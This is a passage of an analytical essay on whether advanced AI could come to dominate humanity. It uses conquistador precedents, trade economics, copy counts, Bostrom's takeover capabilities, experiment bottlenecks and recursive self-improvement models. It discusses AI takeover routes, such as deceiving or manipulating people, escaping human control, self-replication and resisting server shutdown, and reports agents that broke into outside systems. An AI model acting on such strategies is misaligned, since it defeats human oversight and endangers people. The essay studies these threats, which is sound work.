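By the later figures, livestock make up about 58% of the weight of all mammals, humans 36% and wild mammals less than 6%. Much of the change is recent. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. That combined weight is now about 1,100 million tonnes.

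Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago, and that wild mammals have declined by roughly 85% overall. By these estimates, less than a third of the lost weight disappeared before farming began. Foragers were able to eliminate most of the largest species, but farming and industry caused most of the decline in wild mammals as a whole.

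All these figures are rough, especially the older ones. Bar-On and colleagues relied on a 2008 estimate of mammal biomass before the extinctions and warned that such values are very hard to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that many people who repeated the comparison ignored the warning. If the land once supported more large plant-eaters than estimated, wild mammals have declined further than the comparison suggests. Present figures are also disputed. Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate that just 158 species of wild land mammal weigh 55 million tonnes in total. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) objected in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method implies implausibly large populations and that about 85% of the weight came from ten species. But even 55 million tonnes would be less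 than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total weight of mammals has grown about fourfold since before the extinctions, because people and their animals now eat food that farmers grow for them. Technology therefore let people and their animals add to the total as well as take over the share that wild mammals had before.

Human dominance looks much less complete outside mammals. Bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, more than a thousand times as much as humans, though the estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten. Termites weigh about as much as people do, and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) weigh several times as much. *The sizes of life* finds most of the world's biomass in microbes and large plants, with relatively little in between. Humans rank higher by movement than by weight. Milo (2025) multiplied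 the mass of animals by the distance they travel and found that the total for humans is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. Marine animals still have a higher total than humans, although fishing and whaling have halved their movement since 1850.

Some wild species have gained from human success. Scientific American reports that wild boar have benefited from the loss of wolves and other predators. Rats and head lice live off people directly, and nobody has managed to get rid of them despite strong reasons to. These animals breed quickly, hide well and can use what people produce without their permission. Cattle have gained even more in numbers, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct, so the species survives only in herds that people own.

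"Dominate" therefore needs a narrower meaning than the argument usually gives it. People can probably wipe out any large land animal, and they decide what lives on much of the best land. They have never displaced bacteria, partly because most bacteria live in deep rock or under the seabed, where people want nothing, and partly because people would die without the bacteria in their soil and guts. A much more capable AI might likewise control the things it cared about and leave much else alone. How humans fared would depend on whether they were more like deep-sea microbes or large animals on useful land. The large animals seem the closer comparison, since people occupy land and use energy that an AI could also use.

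### Three conquests

Humans came to dominate other species with better minds as well as better tools. Wars between human societies can show what technology and organisation do when general intelligence is equal. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, collected three examples in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020).

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and sixteen horses. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men, met the emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, and took him prisoner that day while the emperor's army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Pizarro occupied the Inca capital a year later.

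The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and more support from home than the two Spaniards had. He set out to control Indian Ocean trade for Portugal by seizing the strategic ports. Portugal was a small country, and in Kokotajlo's view it had no obvious technological lead over India, China or the Middle East. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo credits him with completing the plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden failed that year and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515. He took ports rather than large territories, and the Portuguese never gained complete control of the spice trade.

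Kokotajlo was arguing against the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from the same year, he called this too simple a model of how military conflicts work. The conquistadors controlled a tiny fraction of the world's resources and started out knowing little about the places they attacked. Their technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so. He argued that a modest lead combined with cunning was enough, because they could use it to gain control of much larger forces.

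He admitted he was not a historian. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down what he expected to find when he read further. He guessed that guns had mattered mainly because they frightened people who had never seen them. For Cortés he ranked steel armour first, then horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave himself only a 20% chance of getting the whole order right. After reading several history books, he said in the talk that his overall opinion had not changed.

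### Disease, allies and divisions

Readers of the original post mostly objected that he had underrated disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, in the middle of the war, and killed the emperor who had just driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. An epidemic, perhaps also smallpox, had probably killed the previous Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war over the throne. If disease decided these wars, the wars are poor precedents for a takeover through better technology or strategy. An AI might create a deadly disease, but one reader thought this risk should be considered without using the conquistadors as evidence.

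Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque, since people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same infections as Europeans. But he accepted part of the criticism, and added that small forces can win like this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". The reply preserves his general claim, but without the two American cases his remaining example is a commander who captured a string of ports with a navy behind him, which is much less dramatic than the overthrow of an empire.

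The other main explanation is that local people did most of the fighting. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and with cities that resented paying them tribute. Kokotajlo himself estimated that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an essay in a student history journal, describes the empire as a hegemony whose members could defect. Gardiner also warns that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and treated native people as childlike, so their accounts probably exaggerate how much Spanish skill achieved.

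A Mexican coalition arguably overthrew the Aztecs with Spanish help, and one critic even denied that the Spaniards had conquered the region. Kokotajlo answered by pointing to what followed, including the suppression of native religions and the terrible conditions in the silver mines of Potosí. The Tlaxcalans fought on the winning side and received some privileges, but they still became subjects of the Spanish king. The Spaniards could call on ships and reinforcements from overseas, while epidemics kept reducing the number of people who might resist them.

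Kokotajlo's argument can largely accommodate the role of allies. When a critic argued that a conqueror must leave soldiers behind to hold each territory, Kokotajlo replied that conquerors had often turned the conquered into new soldiers. Cortés sent mostly native armies against neighbouring peoples soon after Tenochtitlan fell. But the need for allies does count against any version of the argument in which a brilliant newcomer prevails alone. The Spaniards needed existing quarrels, and they could exploit them only because the states they met already had armies, roads and stores of food.

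The three examples are also all successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Unlike the Incas, the Maya had no single ruler whose capture could paralyse the whole society. A fair estimate of the odds would have to include all such expeditions, and would probably show that most small forces with a modest lead did not conquer anything on this scale. Kokotajlo needs only the weaker claim that such conquests sometimes happen.

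Spaniards, Aztecs and Incas had the same kind of brain, so the Spanish conquests are not direct evidence about superior minds. The conquerors' steel, horses and ships came from the Old World, which had a long head start. This supports the critics' emphasis on inherited technology and organisation. It also helps the proponents, because it shows that conquest did not require a difference in general intelligence. An AI with only ordinary human ability but a better position might therefore be able to achieve dominance.

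### Would trade protect the weaker side?

Albuquerque's employers wanted to profit from trade and decided that the best way was to capture it by force. Yet many people expect advanced AI to trade with humans rather than attack them. They often rely on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

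Suppose that in one day an AI can make 100 chips or 100 loaves of bread, while a group of people can make one chip or ten loaves. For every loaf baked, the AI gives up one chip, while the people give up only a tenth of a chip. If the AI trades four chips for eight loaves, it ends up four chips ahead, because baking the loaves itself would have meant making eight fewer chips. The people get four chips for less than a day's work, when making them would have taken four days. Both sides are better off, even though the AI is ten times better at baking and a hundred times better at making chips.

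The calculation takes for granted that each side keeps what it owns. Let T be what the stronger party gains from trade, V the value of what it could seize, and C the cost of seizing it. If it cares only about its own gain, it will prefer trade when

T > V − C.

In the example, T is four chips a day. If the people live on land where the AI could make another 20 chips a day, and taking the land would use resources worth five, then seizure brings in a net 15, far more than trade. Laws, weapons and the risk of retaliation protect the weaker party by raising C, but comparative advantage does not raise it.

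Nor does it guarantee that the weaker party can earn a living. The stronger one may bid up the price of land and energy until the weaker can no longer afford them. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors could do the work for less than it cost to feed and house a horse.

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that humans don't trade with ants mainly because nobody can explain to an ant what they want and what they will give in return. People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often make the comparison with ants, which suggests that ants have nothing humans want, or that humans could simply take it. Grace responds that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects away from crops or repairing things in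 spaces too small for hands, and that humans can't get this work by killing the ants. Humans can make agreements with each other and could presumably make them with an AI.

Her argument works best for services that need the other party's willing cooperation. In northern Mozambique, honey hunters use a special call to attract wild birds called honeyguides, which lead them to bees' nests and eat the wax left behind. This is close to trade, and it depends on a signal that both sides understand. But humans own most of the animals that are useful to them. They don't need to bargain with cattle, because they can fence them in and breed them for the traits they want.

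Cortés communicated through an interpreter, Malintzin, who became one of his most valuable advisers. He used her to negotiate alliances and to demand submission. Communication makes threats and deception possible as well as trade. So Grace seems right that the ant comparison is a bad argument against trade with AI, though her reply gives little reason to expect the terms of that trade to be good or to last.

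Commenters on the essay disagreed about how long an AI would need humans. One thought that any AI strong enough to take control would also be strong enough to gain by phasing people out, because few goals are best served by human bodies. Another pointed out that AI currently can't do anything without people, and hadn't heard an explanation of how it would end this dependence. Both may be right, but about different times. While the dependence lasts, T is large and attacking people would destroy much of what the AI needs. If machines can eventually do the same work more cheaply, T shrinks and the other side of the inequality matters more.

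### When an advantage became dominance

The size of the lead explains surprisingly little. People have a far greater advantage over lice than Pizarro had over the Incas, yet lice survive. It mattered more whether the weaker side had time to respond. Hanson argues that rivals copy a leader's innovations, and the Incas did, but copying takes time. Four years after Cajamarca, Manco Inca led a huge rebellion in which his men used captured Spanish weapons and he learned to ride a horse. By then the Spaniards held his capital and had thousands of native allies. The moas could not respond at all, because they evolved too slowly to develop a defence within a few human generations, whereas bacteria can evolve resistance to a new drug within years.

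The stronger side also needed a reason to displace the weaker one. Hunters wanted meat, farmers wanted land, and the Spaniards wanted gold and labour. The outcome depended on what the stronger side wanted. Mammoths disappeared because they were most useful dead, while cattle and conquered people were more useful alive and survived under someone else's control.

Finally, the winners had to live off the places they entered. Burke and Cortés both led small parties of Europeans into regions where local people knew far more than they did. Burke could not live off the land, but Cortés's army ate maize that Mexican farmers had grown, and Tlaxcalan carriers hauled timbers over the mountains for the ships he used to besiege Tenochtitlan. Enough people in Mexico's existing civilisation were willing to work with him that he did not have to rebuild Spain's there.

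## An AI that starts with human infrastructure

An AI with an internet connection would start in a position more like Cortés's than Burke's. It would have a working civilisation around it, with power stations, factories, laboratories and billions of people who already know how to run them. Proponents of the cascade argument infer that it would not have to repeat the roughly 300,000 years people needed to get from stone tools to microchips, because it could use the microchips that already exist.

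Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that an AI could become something like a civilisation very quickly, because a company with one trained AI can copy it onto as many computers as it owns. They make this argument in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released it. If a future AI needed a million copies of itself to take over the world, they would expect those copies to exist soon after the first one. They don't put much weight on such numbers, though, because they doubt that one instance of an AI will ever be much like one person.

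They also think that an AI could rely on human industry for as long as it needed. It could use existing computers until it had better ones, use existing robots to build more efficient robot factories, and develop its own biotechnology in existing laboratories. Humans "started out naked on the savannah" and still built an industrial civilisation. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, should find this easier, especially if it could start with what people have already built.

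This is a good answer to critics who treat the technological base as a precondition for growth, but it explains less fully how an AI would use that base. Most factories can't run for long without people to load, adjust and repair the machines, and much of these people's knowledge is tacit and unwritten. An AI could rely on them as King relied on the Yandruwandha, and it could hire, persuade or deceive them to get their help. It would need their cooperation at least until machines could replace human labour altogether.

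### How many copies?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, because they could come to rival people in numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined an AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He then estimated how many copies its developers could run, using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's report on the computation that training and running such an AI might take.

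Training an AI takes far more computation than running it for a while. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each running copy. The computation that went into training could then keep one copy running for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

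Karnofsky based the calculation on a hypothetical training run in about 2036, not on the computers that existed when he wrote. He also assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate with the same training run reduces the number of copies to about 30 million, still far more than the number of people any company employs.

A rough calculation for existing hardware gives a similar order of magnitude. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its theoretical peak. If a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Karnofsky assumes, one such chip could run at most ten copies, and a million chips could run at most ten million. Companies own several million chips at least this powerful. They don't have an AI that matches a person at all kinds of tasks,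 and nobody knows whether 10¹⁴ operations per second would be enough to run one. Yudkowsky and Soares's guess for GPT-5 is much lower, partly because they were estimating how many instances run to meet demand, rather than how many all the world's hardware could run.

The number of copies may overstate how much they could achieve. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so if one can't solve a problem, a million may fail in the same way. Kremer's model, in which more people have more ideas, works better for people who differ from one another. Operators can give copies different instructions and information, which should help, though it is unclear how much.

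People could switch off the servers, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for an AI population trying to overpower humanity, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. He thinks such a population would probably find some way to protect itself, for instance with the help of human allies who officially owned the property where the servers stood. He compares the copies to an enormous population of highly skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. The comparison makes the danger easy to imagine, but unlike those people, the AI would at first be running on someone else's computers.

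### Capability and power

Even a very large population of AIs would need some way of turning its work into control over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he listed six capabilities that would be especially useful to an AI seeking such control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes them as follows:

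- intelligence amplification, to improve its own mind;
- strategising, to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition;
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control;
- hacking, to obtain computers, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, to create military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, to earn money.

Bostrom calls these "superpowers" only when an AI's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI might reach this level in one area and then use that strength to develop the others. For example, an AI that excels at AI research could give itself better social skills. Several items on the list also depend on human infrastructure, since an AI on a desert island would have nobody to manipulate and nothing to hack.

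The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the summary quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had attributed human dominance to a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain. Davis pointed out that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A supercomputer might therefore surpass people in intelligence as an elephant surpasses a mouse, without a matching gain in power. His point counts against any simple rule relating brain size to power. It is less convincing for AI systems that can already read, write and program, since elephants lack the abilities that let humans accumulate technology.

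The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar objection using human examples in *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026). He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. If intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, the leaders of the most powerful countries would be the most intelligent people alive. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

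Readers replied that intelligence can matter for power even if other traits do too, and that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and share memories among the copies. Patel's examples, like Chollet's, come from the narrow range of human ability. But he seems right that an AI that needs people's help must first get them to cooperate. Money may be enough for many purposes, since people often work for clients they have never met, but it is unlikely to be enough to command an army.

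The distinction between intelligence and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to what Jebari and Lundborg call techne, and argue that people's power comes more from their mastery of tools than from their biology. Those tools include AI, so an AI working alone would have to surpass teams of people equipped with other AI systems.

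They also doubt that intelligence is well defined enough for comparisons between species to mean much. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that size is also poorly defined. It is debatable whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. This is a good reply to the claim that "superintelligence" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have great power, which may also depend on outside resources.

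### Manufacturing with molecules

Some proponents think an AI could bypass most of the industrial economy through molecular manufacturing, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler proposed tiny machines that would build products by controlling where individual molecules react, and that could also copy themselves. In a biological version, modified cells or proteins would do much of the building.

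A technology like this would greatly reduce what an AI needs. If the machines could use common elements such as carbon, most mines and long supply chains would become unnecessary. If they could make many different products, the AI would need fewer specialised factories and fewer people to work in them. Because the machines could copy themselves, a few could become many without anyone building a plant for each batch. They would still need energy, raw materials and correct designs, and ordinary laboratories would have to make the first machines.

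Living things are the main reason to think this is physically possible. A tree builds itself mostly from air and water, using sunlight. Some bacteria can copy themselves in about twenty minutes, and every cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. So no law of physics rules out molecular machinery that reproduces. It doesn't follow that similar machinery could make a computer chip or a steel beam, which no organism has grown.

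The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, disputed Drexler's proposals in a published exchange in 2003. He argued that mechanical fingers could not place single atoms, because the fingers would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed to enzymes and ribosomes. Smalley replied that these work in water and can't make materials like steel or silicon crystals. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such manufacturing systems would work, and recommended experiments.

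One can also accept that molecular manufacturing is possible but doubt that an AI could design it by thought alone. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which knew the rules of its game, a designer of molecular machines would have to find out how real materials behave, and failed attempts would use up time and supplies. If this took a year or more, the AI would depend on ordinary industry in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require molecular manufacturing, because existing factories might be enough, but an AI that developed it quickly could stop needing people much sooner.

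### Thinking and waiting

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with work. *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, takes its title from his word for the belief that a sufficiently clever mind can solve problems just by thinking about them. He agreed that machines would probably become smarter than people, but expected "not much" to happen the day after they did.

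His main reason was that an intelligence needs experiments and prototypes to get results, and many experiments take a fixed amount of time. Nobody can learn how cells age just by reading the existing papers, because they don't contain enough data, and a cleverer researcher can't make cells metabolise faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn what happens to subatomic particles. Simulations can run quickly, but someone has to check them against reality.

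A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fraction p of a project consists of thinking and the rest of waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes s times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a ten-year project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting, making the thinking a thousand times faster cuts eight years to about three days but leaves the two years of waiting. The whole project is then about five times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could not push it past five.

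The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies similar reasoning to the economy. Writing is a poor substitute for buildings, so if AI made writing a hundred times faster but didn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size. The formula gives about the same answer if writing and construction each make up half the work and people want them in fixed proportions.

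The result depends heavily on how much of the work is waiting, which is hard to estimate. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that brains a thousand times faster would speed up AI research about fiftyfold, which implies that only about 2% of the work can't be hurried. The share could be much higher for research on human ageing, because some questions are about what happens over many years, and an experimenter may have to wait for the answer.

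### Fewer experiments

Applying Amdahl's law here means assuming that a better thinker needs the same experiments as a worse one. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, questions this because a more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would need a thousand to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the same online supplement. Sometimes earlier observations already contain the answer, so the test is unnecessary, or a faster test may be just as reliable. A researcher can also run many quick but unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one and do the extra work of untangling the results.

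Suppose that better planning cuts the waiting in the ten-year project to a tenth, from two years to 73 days. The whole project then becomes about 48 times faster. If the waiting falls to a hundredth, as it might if ten experiments replaced a thousand, the project takes about ten days and is more than 350 times faster. So the quality of thought could matter far more than its speed. As with the tests of nardoo, this only works if the waiting consists of many experiments that a good planner can omit or run together, rather than a single two-year trial.

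AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, shows that thought can sometimes replace experiments. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years. Protein folding was one of the problems that an AI quickly solved in the scenario Kelly had mocked. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over roughly fifty years. In fields without such data, someone would have to collect it first.

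*Think Twice* also argues from history that people often miss discoveries within their reach. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded one flew in 1783. Around 100 BC somebody built the Antikythera mechanism, a set of about thirty bronze gears that displayed the positions of the sun, moon and planets, and nobody seems to have built anything comparable for more than 1,400 years. The balloon is a good example of a missing idea, but someone had clearly thought of the mechanism, so it is arguably a better example of a lost skill, like those the Tasmanians may have lost. Such opportunities are much easier to notice afterwards, so we can't infer from these examples how many are available now.

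The essay's other historical example is the Second World War, when, by its account, engineers invented radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. It suggests that an AI could match the causes of this progress, which included more money, more researchers, harder work and closer collaboration. But Britain had working radar stations before the war, and a German jet flew a few days before it began. The example also partly supports the critics, because the Manhattan Project needed huge factories and more than 100,000 workers as well as brilliant physicists.

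Parallel experiments raise the same difficulty. *Think Twice* describes an automated system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using a tiny drop of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. They could do a great deal of chemistry quickly, but someone would have to build the warehouses, manufacture the machines, connect the electricity and keep the chemicals coming. Good planning could make this much more efficient, but a cargo ship would still take weeks to cross the Pacific. Physical logistics therefore limits even an AI that needs few experiments, unless something like molecular manufacturing removes the need for most of it.

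### Tests that need permission

Some delays come more from people than from physical limits. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which learned its games in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Both improved through a feedback loop in which better performance produced better data. AlphaZero's mistakes hurt no one, but driving mistakes could kill people, so developers had to expand road tests slowly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra describes two causes of delay in Narayanan's argument. Developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still has faults.

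The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If self-driving cars took twenty years, the reason was probably that their software needed far more data than a person does, and future AI may not have this weakness. This is a strong reply about learning to drive, but regulators would probably also want evidence that a new system was safe, and collecting it takes time even if the system learned quickly. Teenagers, by contrast, benefit from a licensing system built on a century of experience with human drivers.

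The two sides also disagree about how quickly organisations will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about new software. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to organise it. The project argues that the boldest users will determine the pace, especially AI companies, governments and armed forces. Both descriptions can be accurate, because changing how a hospital works may take years even though a doctor can consult a chatbot in a minute.

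In a September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their main claim that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so society has many opportunities to influence the outcome. They think many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, and that even an AI that improved its own design could not overcome them.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that these limits *should* lie outside the system, and describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. This matters for the cascade argument because rules work only against those who obey them or can be caught. A hospital's approval process delays a company that wants to sell it software, but it doesn't stop an AI that rents servers under a false name. A slow chemical reaction delays everyone, including an AI that ignores every rule. Their argument is therefore more convincing about the ordinary economic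 effects of AI than about an AI that acts without permission.

### Recent evidence

Researchers have begun to connect AI systems to real laboratories, which gives some idea of how much of the work still needs humans. In 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse described Robin, a system that looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed the hypotheses, suggested experiments and analysed the results, while human scientists did the laboratory work. Robin identified an existing eye drug as a promising candidate.

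In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported another project in which robots did much of that work as well. GPT-5 designed experiments to make protein production cheaper, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen by about 40%. People still prepared the materials and improved the procedures. The result was for a single test protein.

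Kelly was right that reactions take time, but the laboratory ran an average of 6,000 of them per round. This suggests that automation can avoid much of the waiting when experiments are small, similar and easy to measure. The project is much weaker evidence about experiments that need a new instrument or a patient. Ginkgo had spent years building the laboratory before GPT-5 used it, so the project better supports the claim that an AI can benefit from existing infrastructure than the claim that it could build its own.

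The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied whether AI systems could obtain part of this infrastructure by copying themselves onto other computers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute found that success on component skills for self-replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It used simplified environments and thought that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Success rates on separate steps can also overstate the chance of completing the whole task. If a plan had five steps and each independently succeeded 60% of the time, all five would succeed only about 8% of the time. An agent that could try again after a failure would do better, unless the failure alerted someone.

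In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. The incidents make it harder to argue that an AI would stay within the hardware its developers gave it. They are not evidence that an agent could operate a factory, or keep itself running for long against determined opposition. For now, AI systems need much less human help to use computers than to use any other part of the technological base, and much of the work of improving AI is done on computers.

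## AI systems that improve AI on fixed hardware

Companies often improve their AI without buying new chips. Their researchers find ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power, or to get better answers from an existing model, mostly by writing code and running tests. If AI systems took over this research, they could keep producing better successors on the same machines, without waiting for new mines, factories or power stations. This version of the cascade requires less change to the physical world than any other. In its extreme form, a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays constant. Such an explosion depends entirely on feedback, unlike the sudden jump that Byrnes expects from a new kind of AI.

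Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, though people use the term for anything from a little help with coding to runaway growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that AI systems could do all of this research and still make slower and slower progress, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. An explosion therefore might not follow once machines can design better machines, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

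### Returns to research

The basic model has only two quantities. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much work a given set of chips can do when running it, and let E be all the research that has ever gone into that software. Suppose that

A = E^r.

The exponent r, known as the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when E doubles once. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the rate of research is proportional to A.

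Each doubling of A then needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.25, this factor is about 0.87, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Suppose the first takes 12 months. The second then takes a little over ten months and the tenth about three and a half. After ten doublings, or just under six years, the software is a thousand times better. All the later doublings, however many there are, fit into the next two years, because the whole series adds up to

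12 / (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93 months.

Taken literally, the model predicts infinitely good software in less than eight years, but something it leaves out would stop the process before that point.

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. The tenth takes nearly five years, and a thousandfold improvement takes almost 25 years instead of six. As with Fermi's pile, a small difference near the threshold has large consequences. But a loop with r below one can still speed up progress a great deal. With the same r but a constant number of researchers, each doubling would take 2.4 times as long as the one before, rather than 19% longer.

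Two effects tend to keep r low. Researchers working at the same time repeat some of each other's work, and they usually make the easy discoveries first. For example, once they have removed the duplicate text from a set of training data, they have to look for a different improvement. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

### How large is r?

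If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues put efficiency growth at threefold a year. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, because the leading companies' staff and the world's supply of AI chips both grew roughly that fast. This makes r equal to 1, which is the threshold. They also list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of developing a model. If effort still tripled each year, those figures would put r at about 0.4 and 2.1.

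Other researchers have estimated r from the history of particular fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied computer vision and language models. Tadepalli (2026) collected their results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and added his own estimate, which mainly concerns the cost of running AI rather than training it. The last column of the table applies the basic model to each central estimate.

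| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

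Every range includes values on both sides of the threshold of 1 except the one for language models, and the bottom of that range is barely above 1. The language-model estimate is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion. All the estimates cover a period in which human researchers had more computing power every year.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations to find out where gains in efficiency had come from. According to Tadepalli, they accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Only a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. If that were the right rate for a company with a fixed stock of chips, r would be only about 0.1.

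That rate may not apply when hardware is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies kept building larger models, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited those models. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips might look for different methods and find some. Nobody has run a leading AI company on a fixed supply of chips, so it is hard to know how much they would find.

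### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The basic model assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't true today. To assess the current loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much a gain in AI capability adds to research effort and by how much an improvement in software adds to capability. If the product exceeds one, progress can keep accelerating without more chips or staff.

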